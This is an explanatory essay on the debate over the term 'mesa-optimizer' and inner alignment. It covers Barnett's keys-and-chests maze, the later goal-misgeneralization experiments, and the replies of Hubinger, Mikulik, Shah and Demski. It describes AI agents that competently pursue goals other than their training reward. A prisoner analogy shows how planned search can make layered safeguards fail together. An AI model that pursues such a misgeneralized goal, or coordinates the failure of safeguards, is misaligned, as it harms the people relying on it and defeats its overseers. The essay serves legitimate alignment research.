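# Is "mesa-optimizer" too narrow a term? Matthew Barnett's question about inner alignment

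## The 2019 definition and Barnett's objection to it

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that runs its own optimization, generating possible actions, scoring them against a goal and picking the best. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the word in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper about how a trained model could come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Six months later, in a short post titled *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that a model can go wrong in the way the paper describes without optimizing anything. The dispute is about both which word best fits the problem and whether a system that does no internal search can be dangerous, and people easily confuse these two questions.

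### How training selects a model

Developers choose a score, such as the number of games won, and a training procedure that raises it, rather than writing a neural network's behaviour by hand. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the network's numerical weights in the direction that would have improved the score on recent examples. The score depends only on what the network does, so training strengthens any internal arrangement that produces high-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give the example of a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when trash is near. If grabbing then earns reward, the circuit gains influence, as would a different circuit that led to the same grabbing.

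A model can therefore score well for reasons its designers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in those mazes. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Better feedback does not remove this ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model whose training labels are always correct. The model may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

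Recent experiments suggest that agents' preferences are often orderly even when the training reward doesn't fix them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in small mazes, or two objects in successive stages, and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object. In about 90 per cent of cases, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often on pairs not used in the fitting. The training reward had not fixed these preferences, which tended to depend more on shape than on colour.

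### What the 2019 paper defines

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. "Explicit search" is used here as shorthand for generating candidates, scoring them against such an objective, and choosing the best. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches over weights, and a planning program qualifies because it searches over plans. An image classifier generally does not qualify, even though an optimizer produced it.

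When training produces a model that does explicit search, both the training process and the model are optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score by which it selects is the base objective. The trained model is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it chooses among its own outputs is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training found that performed well, and nobody specifies it.

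Inner alignment, in the paper's narrow sense, is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. An agent that searched for routes to red things would be a failure of inner alignment even if "reach a door" was exactly the right reward. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in all the situations it may meet later.

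"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses humans as its main example. Evolution, the base optimizer, selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while human brains also run goal-directed optimization, which is how people come to build computers or decide against having children. The paper offers this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it probably won't survive close scrutiny.

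"Risks from Learned Optimization" bases its definition on a system's inner workings because a definition based on effects would include too much. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the optimizing. The paper calls the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its behavioural objective. More formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, an idealized version of the techniques that infer a reward from behaviour. But every object has a behavioural objective, and it isn't useful to know that the bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap.

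A second reason has to do with prediction. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so one should expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar surroundings. In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that its concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that search provides enough structure for coherence, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. Barnett's objection is about whether search is necessary.

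### The maze of chests and keys

Barnett had already proposed a test case in September 2019, a few days after Evan Hubinger suggested creating a mesa-optimizer for empirical study. It was a game on a maze-like grid containing keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by stepping on it and can carry any number of keys. If it steps on a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, and both the key and the chest are used up. If it has no key, nothing happens, and it can still walk past the chest. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, not for collecting keys.

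In the training mazes, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, and episodes are short enough that the agent almost never runs out of keys to collect. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn the simple substitute goal of collecting keys, since it would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key. In the test mazes, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. The analogy is with human appetite, since calories were scarce in the ancestral environment and people still crave them now that they are abundant.

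A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the substitute works in one maze and fails in the other. Suppose each episode lasts 60 steps and an agent follows the rule "go to the nearest key", ignoring chests, so that each step is as likely to land on a chest as on any other tile.

| | Training maze | Test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Open tiles | 200 | 800 |
| Keys | 5 | 40 |
| Chests | 40 | 5 |
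| Steps from one key to the next | 12 | 4 |
| Keys the rule collects | 5 | 15 |
| Chests it crosses by chance | 60 × 40/200 = 12 | 60 × 5/800 ≈ 0.4 |
| Chests it opens | about 4 | under 0.4 on average |
| Chests a chest-seeking agent opens | about 4 | about 4 |

In training, one tile in five holds a chest, so a twelve-step walk between keys crosses 2.4 chests on average, and the agent nearly always uses each key before it finds another. It reaches the fifth key on its last step, too late to use it. A chest-seeking agent does no better, so the training score does not distinguish the two policies. In the test maze, one tile in 160 holds a chest. The key-seeking agent navigates just as well there, but it ends the episode with around fifteen keys and usually no reward.

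Barnett wanted the test maze to be much larger than any in training, so that success at finding keys would count as real competence. He also proposed two hand-coded agents, one following the best policy for collecting keys and the other the best policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong goal. It was unclear whether training would produce a key-seeker. One commenter expected an agent that could see the whole board to discover the better policy, and suggested showing it only the five-by-five patch around it. Other researchers later ran the experiment. Because the comparison with hand-coded agents is based only on behaviour, it would identify a key-seeker whether or not the agent used internal search. Another commenter doubted that key-collecting would prove mesa-optimization if the policy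 were simple enough.

### Barnett's argument

By December that doubt had become a case against the definition. It runs roughly as follows.

1. By the paper's definition, a mesa-optimizer does explicit search.
2. Humans do most of their optimizing implicitly. They therefore fail the definition, although they are supposed to be its prototype.
3. A simple feedforward network, one that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, can learn to head for the nearest key. It applies a heuristic and does no search, yet it shows the failure that inner alignment is about.
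4. Explicit search is therefore not necessary for that failure.

Barnett concludes that researchers should describe the worry as "malign generalization", meaning that a system trained on one objective does something in use that is so bad that complete failure would have been preferable. Mesa-optimizers might still be a natural class of systems prone to this. But if even humans are not mesa-optimizers, Barnett sees little reason to expect mesa-optimizers to be the main real-world examples.

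The claim about humans is shakier. In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* Barnett suggested that the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics do most of the narrowing before any selection happens. Psychologists would accept some of this. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* starts from the observation that people could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment and never consider most of them as options. But *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) reports that when people choose among three snacks, the values of all three affect the choice, and people revise those values while deliberating. That looks a good deal like scoring a small set of candidates. Barnett falls back on the word "explicitly", counting an objective as explicit only if one could easily extract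 it, and predicts that extracting a coherent reward function from a brain will prove very difficult. Even so, the 2019 paper said only that human behaviour does not consist *merely* of heuristics, which is compatible with most of it being heuristic.

The feedforward network makes a better counterexample. In Barnett's example, it could follow the wall when no key is in view and otherwise move towards the key. The network makes a selection only at the last layer, where it picks the move with the highest output value, and those values need not represent any objective. Barnett had not trained and inspected such a network, but a possible case is enough for the point about necessity.

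It is less useful for answering the question of danger. An agent that hoards keys and opens no chests earns zero, just as a broken agent would, so its failure is not malign by Barnett's own definition. When a commenter asked for realistic cases of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, Barnett admitted to not having argued the point adequately and instead argued that humans are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, so danger does not require a mesa-optimizer. This argument depends entirely on the claim that humans are not mesa-optimizers.

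Barnett also explained why the word "optimizer" comes so readily to mind. An observer may use it because they know that a system searches internally, or because they don't know how the system works and find its behaviour easiest to predict by supposing that it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this second practice the intentional stance. It means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone watching the key-seeker could predict its behaviour well by supposing that it likes keys. Someone who could read the network would predict it better, because the wall-following rule also describes what the system does when there are no keys.

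The key-seeker falls between the paper's two extremes. It does no explicit search, but unlike the bottle cap it has an informative behavioural objective, which an observer can use to predict where it will go in an unfamiliar maze. Barnett thought the choice of definition would also affect research. If people assume that a network contains an explicit objective, they may build tools to extract it, and those tools will work poorly if the network contains only a collection of heuristics.

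### Where "malign generalization" came from

Barnett credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, who had taken the underlying distinction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In February 2018 Christiano distinguished two ways a system can fail in new situations. In a benign failure, the system does not know how to handle the novelty and performs poorly or erratically. In a malign failure, it still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, made the same distinction in *2-D Robustness* (2019), which treats capabilities and alignment as separate axes, so a system may keep one in new situations without the other. Mikulik added that for some systems people might prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, which is close to the test Barnett later adopted.

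Wijk's post of August 2019, *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*, tries to state the alignment problem without relying on words like "agency", "goal" or "optimization". ("Prosaic" refers to AI built by roughly current methods.) Wijk describes training as drawing random models from some initial distribution until one passes a test, which can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will face. A malign failure is a model that generalizes competently but not in the way people want, with potentially catastrophic effects. In Wijk's deliberately contrived example, developers simulate robot designs until one clears all the garbage from a dump. In a real dump, the robot clears the garbage by building self-replicating machines that go on to consume the earth. The robot's only knowledge is how to build those machines from materials in a dump.

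Each successive definition of the term requires less. Christiano's includes a goal, and Wijk's drops the goal but keeps competence. Barnett's requires only that the outcome be worse than total failure, so it includes cases that Christiano would have classed as benign, such as a confused controller that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant. With less theory behind it, the label applies more widely but gives less guidance about what to look for inside a system.

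### Wijk's reason for keeping the narrow focus

Wijk removed agency from the definition of the problem but reintroduced it as a hypothesis. Wijk conjectured that if training strongly favours models with short descriptions and tests them across a sufficiently general range of situations, a large share of the models that pass will internally maximize expected utility, meaning that they choose the action they expect to do best by some fixed measure of value. If so, avoiding malign generalization would largely mean avoiding misaligned mesa-optimizers, and the 2019 paper's focus on them would be reasonable even though the worry is broader.

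Hubinger and colleagues had sketched a mechanism that points the same way. Let an environment contain *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has a budget *P* of optimization, in bits. It can spend the budget on tuning heuristics, which it must spread over all *N* situations, or it can spend *f(x)* of it on a model that does *x* bits of search for itself whenever it acts. Each situation then receives

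(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f′(x)* = *N*, so another bit of run-time search is worthwhile as long as training uses fewer than *N* bits to produce it. A more varied environment therefore favours more search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. A preference for short descriptions also favours search, since a general maze-solving procedure takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze. A penalty on computing time, however, favours ready-made heuristics, and some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, can be played perfectly with simple rules.

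All of this is consistent with Barnett's counterexample. The chests-and-keys maze is a small, uniform world, the kind in which the toy model predicts heuristics. The counterexample shows that a model can pursue the wrong goal without search, while Wijk's conjecture concerns which models will be common once training becomes broad. Wijk was not confident in the conjecture. Real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about, and Wijk thought both facts might make them less like idealized utility maximizers. Wijk was also uncomfortable resting humanity's safety on such an assumption.

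A weaker version of the conjecture is only that developers will be able to find some training setup that produces utility maximizers, and could then choose to use it. Wijk found this option appealing because people might be able to predict what a maximizer will do by understanding its goal, whereas nobody has the vocabulary to describe a stranger kind of mind. The opposite policy, selecting against agent-like designs, seemed risky to Wijk because it might produce models that generalize just as broadly and "just look a lot weirder".

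## The case for requiring search, and the replies to it

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied to Barnett under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the most worrying models probably all do some sort of search internally, at least to the extent that humans do, but was definitely uncertain about this. Like Wijk's hypothesis about broad training, this is a prediction about the systems people will build, so a single possible exception such as the key-seeker does not refute it. Barnett had argued that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, but Hubinger's prediction requires only as much search as humans do.

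### Why danger might require search

Hubinger's main reason for requiring search was capability. In January 2020, Hubinger conceded that a simple agent that doesn't search can appear to keep its skills but lose its objective, but thought that skills robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to need optimization. Heuristics work in the situations that shaped them, while a system that can generate and score plans may find a good one in a situation its training never covered.

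A rough calculation shows how much scoring can add. If the quality of a system's candidate plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a system that can recognize the best plan does far better than one that acts on its first idea. The gain is smaller when the scoring is less accurate. If the scores correlate with true quality at only 0.4, picking the top scorer out of 100 gains about one standard deviation, and if the scores are pure noise, it gains nothing.

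Search therefore helps in a new situation only if the system can work out its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. One participant thought it extremely unclear that a trained model would manage all three. Game-playing programs offered mixed evidence. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, examines tens of thousands of positions before it moves. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a much messier game, very well with no built-in search procedure, and commenters could only guess whether its network had learned to search internally. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) had already given a reason to expect less search in trained models. Developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, and the paper argued that it is then generally better for the training process to do most of the optimizing.

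Hubinger's other reason was practical. If dangerous models do search, researchers might be able to separate the objective from the machinery that pursues it, either through the design of the network or with transparency tools, which let people examine its internals. They could then inspect the objective on its own. Mikulik gave a related defence of defining optimizers by their inner workings. Any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, and someone who knows only that the system looks as if it optimizes for some quantity can't tell where. If they also know that the system evaluates that quantity when making decisions, they can at least expect trouble where the evaluation connects badly to the rest of the system.

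By this standard, one agent can count as an optimizer while another that behaves identically does not. A deep Q-network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Mikulik suggested that such a network literally represents its objective and performs a rudimentary optimization each time it picks the maximum, but wasn't confident about the classification. Other training methods adjust the policy directly, and the resulting network need not represent an objective. Whether Barnett's key-seeker counts as an optimizer might therefore depend on how it was trained. That is awkward for anyone who wants the definition to identify dangerous agents, because both versions would hoard the same keys.

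Hubinger nevertheless kept search in the definition. In 2020, a co-author of the 2019 paper commented on a set of definitions Hubinger had just published, asking what "mesa-optimizer" covered. Hubinger replied that it meant something "mechanistically implementing search". Hubinger thought that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central" examples, and that a bag of heuristics probably doesn't count unless the heuristics guide a planning process.

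That last condition may be hard to apply. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the analogy of a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster has no time for a sophisticated tree search and relies on heuristics, but those heuristics come from years of play that often included slow, explicit tree search. Hubinger's definition covers the grandmaster with ten minutes on the clock, but probably not with one second per move.

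### A prisoner who plans for an hour a day

Wei Dai, the commenter who had asked Barnett for a realistic dangerous failure without search, also doubted the claim about humans. Dai argued that the September 11 attackers had surely searched for plans that would serve their goal, and asked for examples of people being highly dangerous without such a search. Barnett accepted that terrorist organizations may deliberate in this way, and that a person who listed possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and chose the one with the lowest cost would certainly count. But he said the claim was about typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food or doing a job.

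Someone else in the thread argued against focusing on typical behaviour, using the example of designing a prison for three people. Alice is obsessed with escape, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her get out. Carol reads, works and socializes, and would leave only if she happened on an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends the remaining hour on escape, about half of it watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and the rest in his cell before bed, thinking hard about how to break out.

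Now give the prison five barriers, each 90 per cent reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together. If the failures are independent, the prison holds her with probability

1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%.

The multiplication works because Carol does nothing to make the failures coincide. Bob looks for a way to make them coincide, perhaps a fire drill that unlocks every door. Once he finds one, his chance of escape is roughly the chance that the plan works, and a sixth barrier that opens in the same drill would not reduce it.

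Alice will find a plan sooner than Bob, but the difference is one of degree. If a good plan takes 50 hours of hard thought, Alice needs five days at ten hours a day, and Bob needs a hundred days at half an hour a day. Bob and Carol spend 96 per cent of their time in the same way, so a psychologist would group them together, but a prison architect has to group Bob with Alice. The commenter concluded that researchers should ask whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

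This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument from humans. Even if most human behaviour is habitual, the most dangerous behaviour may be planned. A model that searched only one per cent of the time could still defeat safeguards whose designers had assumed that failures would be independent.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the argument for risk did not depend on the definition. It requires only that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective, in the intentional-stance sense, does not. The choice of solution does depend on the definition, as Barnett had argued, and Shah did not think that a tool for finding the mesa-objective in a network's weights would work on a system like Bob. One likely reason is that escape is only one of Bob's many motives, so a tool built to find the single quantity he maximizes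 would find nothing, or something misleading. Barnett similarly argued that if evolution were trying to keep humans loyal to genetic fitness, a model of people as maximizers of a single thing would break down rather easily.

### Barnett's switch-case agent

The prisoner analogy doesn't answer Dai's request, since Bob does search. Barnett tried to answer it in a follow-up post on 12 January 2020, which describes an agent that repeatedly classifies the current state of the world and carries out the action sequence stored for that state. Programmers call this kind of branching a switch statement. The agent never compares possible actions against an objective.

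Barnett imagines a simulated lunar lander that is rewarded for landing on a pad marked by two flags. During training the pad is also always red, and the lander learns to rely on the colour. When red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50. When red ground is to the right, it reverses these settings, and when red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35. After training, the lander encounters a blue pad and a red crater, and steers competently into the crater. Barnett conceded that landing safely in a crater might not sound catastrophic, and suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions.

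Barnett called the lander mistaken about where the pad is, but warned that the word was an anthropomorphism. The lander had located the red ground correctly, but its designers didn't want it to go there. One can equally well describe the lander as having a different goal, which is why more knowledge of the terrain would not correct it. A commenter objected that talk of a different goal is just as anthropomorphic, because the lander has no disposition beyond its rules.

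A three-rule lander poses no threat, so Barnett argued that the same structure could reach very high levels of competence. Each branch could call a powerful subroutine, such as one that proves a given theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris. A commenter pointed out that computing a route involves search, and asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics were just as good in complex environments. Barnett replied that the search belonged to a subroutine, while the misalignment was in the outer loop that chose when to call it. The commenter had thought Barnett meant agents with no internal search, and withdrew the objection.

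Barnett's reply does show that misalignment can lie outside an agent's search process. Suppose a delivery agent learned to treat every red building as the depot. An inspector who examined its route planner would find an unobjectionable objective, minimizing travel time, and miss the fault. But the reply is much weaker on the question of danger, because search subroutines are what make the agent formidable, which is close to what Hubinger had said about capability. Neither example fully meets Dai's request for a realistic case without mesa-optimization, since the lander is unrealistic and the agent with subroutines still involves search.

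It may also be hard to tell whether a system searches at all. Another commenter gave the example of ants, which search collectively even if no single ant does. In unusual cases, the same behaviour sends them into a "death spiral". A system could therefore still search as a whole after every subroutine that searches had been removed.

Hubinger responded that a switch-case agent is just an optimizer whose objective is set by a switch statement. Barnett compared such an agent to a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes "the probability of being a doctor in heads-worlds and a lawyer in tails-worlds", but that description seems unnatural, and it is simpler to say that the person is following a conditional instruction. Hubinger saw nothing wrong with piecewise objectives. A fixed switch statement is easy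 to interpret, and once researchers understand its branches, they have a good understanding of the agent's objective. Hubinger thought the hard case was an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization, perhaps many layers deep. Humans seem to work like this, so AI systems might as well.

Barnett answered that past some point the objective explains nothing. For example, a calculator maximizes the probability of producing exactly the outputs that its source code produces, but this description is uninformative. The two positions are compatible if we judge an objective by how much shorter it is than the program it describes. "Get above red ground and descend" is shorter than the lander's program and correctly predicts what it will do near a red crater. An objective with ten thousand special cases is no shorter than the program and doesn't help predict what the system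 will do in a new case. Hubinger's hope of reading objectives depends on dangerous systems having compressible ones, and neither side had evidence about whether they do. Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics, but noted that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing.

### Keeping the goals and dropping the optimizer

Mikulik, who co-wrote the definition, replied to Barnett's original post by separating two claims that the 2019 paper had conflated. "Optimisers" is the claim that optimization is a good description of agents. "Mesa≠Base" is the claim that, however agents are best described, their goals generally differ from the reward used to select them. Mikulik was happy to drop "Optimisers" and thought "Mesa≠Base" was the main point.

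Humans are consistent with "Mesa≠Base". A person who uses contraception has goals that differ from genetic fitness, whether or not the brain contains an explicit objective. The claim also explains how generalization can be malign, while Barnett's term, "malign generalization", only names the problem. If a system competently pursues a goal that differs arbitrarily from the reward, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of the reward. Mikulik therefore opposed switching entirely to Barnett's term, which doesn't refer to goals. Mikulik thought that requiring optimization assumed too much theory but that referring to goals did not, and expected solutions to come from an opinionated view of how agents work. Barnett worried about relying on such a view before researchers understand the phenomenon.

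Shah set out the options as three levels, each a special case of the one before.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most general | The system generalizes badly in any way at all | A confused controller opens the wrong valve |
| Middle | It makes sense to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the training goal | The key-seeker hoards keys |
| Most specific | The system contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function | A planner searches for routes to red things |

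The most specific level is a little narrower than Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which does not mention a world model. Shah complained that readers of the 2019 paper started to worry about the most specific case when they should have focused on the middle one. Shah thought they should ideally test proposed solutions against the most general case too, but expected most proposals to fail there and did not think this necessarily ruled them out. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level despite knowing that this was, strictly, "sinful".

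Shah's and Mikulik's agreement with Barnett is weaker evidence than it looks. In the newsletter, Shah strongly endorsed Barnett's post and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. Shah also disclosed that Barnett had written the post right after the two of them talked, so the endorsement was not independent. Mikulik's concession is stronger evidence, because Mikulik had a stake in the original definition. But Mikulik had already raised a similar doubt about the chests-and-keys proposal before Barnett's objection appeared.

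Shah and Mikulik both liked "inner alignment" as a name for the middle-level problem, though Mikulik found it not quite specific enough. The paper uses the term more narrowly, and even Hubinger's spoken explanations could suggest either use. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described inner alignment as aligning the objective that a model "might end up pursuing" with the loss function, the score that training is designed to reduce. That sounds like the middle level, but Hubinger then called this objective the mesa-objective, which is the paper's narrow term.

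### Search, control and explicit goals

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to the definition for a different reason. Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can produce candidate solutions and get direct feedback on the quality of each. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts on the world as it goes and need not represent any measure of success. The 2019 definition covers only selection, and Demski did not want to restrict the word that much.

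In August 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, so the category includes mesa-searchers as well as thermostat-like rules and memorized interventions. Demski defended the broader category in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, arguing that a searcher and a non-searcher are equally concerning if they are equally effective. If controllers that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, Demski argued, they are still part of the problem but easier to guard against.

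Demski also thought "search" too ambiguous to base a definition on. Heuristic search, methods such as binary search that exploit a problem's structure, calculus, and decision trees all lie between brute-force search and a lookup table. An example shows why the presence of search may matter little. To find the *x* between 0 and 10 that maximizes *x*(10 − *x*), one program tries every whole number and keeps the best, which is 5. Another sets the derivative, 10 − 2*x*, to zero and gets 5 without trying any candidates. A lookup table stores 5. If the objective changes to *x*(20 − *x*), the first two programs both return 10, while the table still returns 5. The calculus program does no search, but it represents an objective that it can pursue in a new setting, which is what makes a planner worrying.

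Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, complained that "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy, so "competent policy" would do. Demski accepted part of this and proposed excluding policies that are totally myopic. A system that answers each question without regard to what follows may give bad answers, but it isn't steering the world toward any outcome. He did not settle on a definition of "totally myopic".

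The calculus example suggests a compromise definition that keeps the explicit objective and drops the search. Demski took this option seriously, and it may offer the best argument for a narrow definition. There is little reason to expect a system that has merely picked up one bad habit to pick up another that serves the same end. Consistent misbehaviour across many new situations is much easier to explain if the system has compressed its strategies into a goal and works out its actions from that. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a single value could break up into many interlocking heuristics that together have the same effect. People do this when they want the benefits of acting on a value without appearing to hold it. The commenter allowed that such a value might be harder, though not impossible, to extend to new situations, and a tool that looked for an explicit objective would not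 find it.

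## How "goal misgeneralization" dropped the search requirement

In November 2020 Hubinger named the wider problem "objective robustness" and kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if pursuing its mesa-objective without making a mistake would lead it to do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. An agent of any kind is objective robust if the same is true of its behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what it does. It is capability robust if it pursues that behavioural objective well in unfamiliar situations.

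Hubinger linked these properties by implication:

- Inner alignment implies objective robustness, because a mesa-optimizer's behaviour should reflect its mesa-objective.
- Objective robustness and outer alignment together imply intent alignment, meaning that flawless pursuit of the agent's behavioural objective would do nothing that people would judge to be bad.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply that the agent actually does nothing of the kind.

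Objective robustness does not imply inner alignment, because a network that follows fixed rules can have objective robustness without having a mesa-objective to align. Barnett's key-seeker can also fail at objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thus accepted that the problem extends beyond systems that search, but he did not change the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

One commenter tested the scheme on a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's goal is fine, so by Hubinger's implications the catastrophe must come from a lack of capability robustness. The commenter couldn't see how a researcher able to build such a system lacked capability.

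### Two ways to divide the problem

In 2021, a group of researchers had trained agents that showed this failure and needed a name for it. They distinguished two approaches. The objective-focused approach, which they found in the 2019 paper and in Hubinger's definitions, concerns whether the base objective is right in every situation and whether the model has adopted it. The generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Shah, concerns whether the model behaves well in training and whether it avoids catastrophe everywhere else.

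Suppose a reward function would have scored blue doors correctly, but the agent trained only on red ones. On the objective-focused view, the reward function is outer aligned and the problem lies in the agent. On the generalization-focused view, it doesn't matter how the function would have scored blue doors, because a score that training never computes can't shape the model. Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused view, but noted that this preference wasn't independent support, since the group had taken the view from Shah's own talks and comments.

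The group called its results failures of objective robustness because many readers associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimization, and the researchers did not want to imply they had demonstrated mesa-optimization. They later switched to Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", partly because "objective robustness failure" was easy to confuse with a badly specified reward.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

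Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the test Barnett proposed and several others in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021). They trained each agent for 200 million steps, usually on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a simple video game. The agents were feedforward networks with no memory, so each move depended only on the current image.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues summarized its behavioural objective as collecting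 as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggested that training favoured this goal because keys gave the agent something to aim for more often than chests did.

Their clearest case was CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made this failure much less common. Another agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

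To separate these cases from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that it was a "device" *d*, a fixed rule for responding to what it sees. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), and *p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

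A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. This is a formal version of the intentional stance. A key-seeker that runs on simple rules can qualify if "it wants keys" predicts its path better than the available rules.

The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using negative log-probabilities, for which lower numbers mean a better explanation. Paths that led reliably to the wrong square scored 14.1 when explained as an agent's and 30 when explained as a device's. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route scored 72 and 69, so the device explanation was slightly better. But these paths were scripted, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The researchers attributed a goal to the keys-and-chests agent based on watching it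 play.

Langosco and colleagues said that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since it showed what the agents did but not how the networks chose their moves. They also argued that mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization can each occur without the other, since a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective and an agent without search may pursue the wrong one. They allowed that a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization might make having a misaligned mesa-optimizer the same thing as goal misgeneralization.

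### How rare the revealing cases can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the experiment to measure how much corrective experience an agent needs. They trained agents mostly on mazes with three keys and ten chests, where collecting keys too eagerly does little harm, and mixed in a small share of mazes with ten keys and three chests, where it does more. With ordinary training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until the second kind of maze made up about 10 per cent of the total.

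A few corrective examples may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 5 per cent of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that fails completely on those levels but plays perfectly on the rest loses only 0.05 on average. If training stops within 0.05 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed letting an adversary choose the training levels to maximize regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. The adversary would concentrate on the revealing levels, so the same agent would lose up to 1 instead of 0.05. They proved that a policy close enough to the optimum against a perfect adversary cannot show goal misgeneralization on any mix of the available levels.

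Real adversaries have to estimate regret. In keys and chests, ACCEL, a method that keeps a stock of high-regret levels and creates variations on them, did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible score on a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. Agents rarely open many chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was probably too low in the levels that mattered. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best score, it prevented the failure at every nonzero share of revealing mazes they tried, down to one in 100,000.

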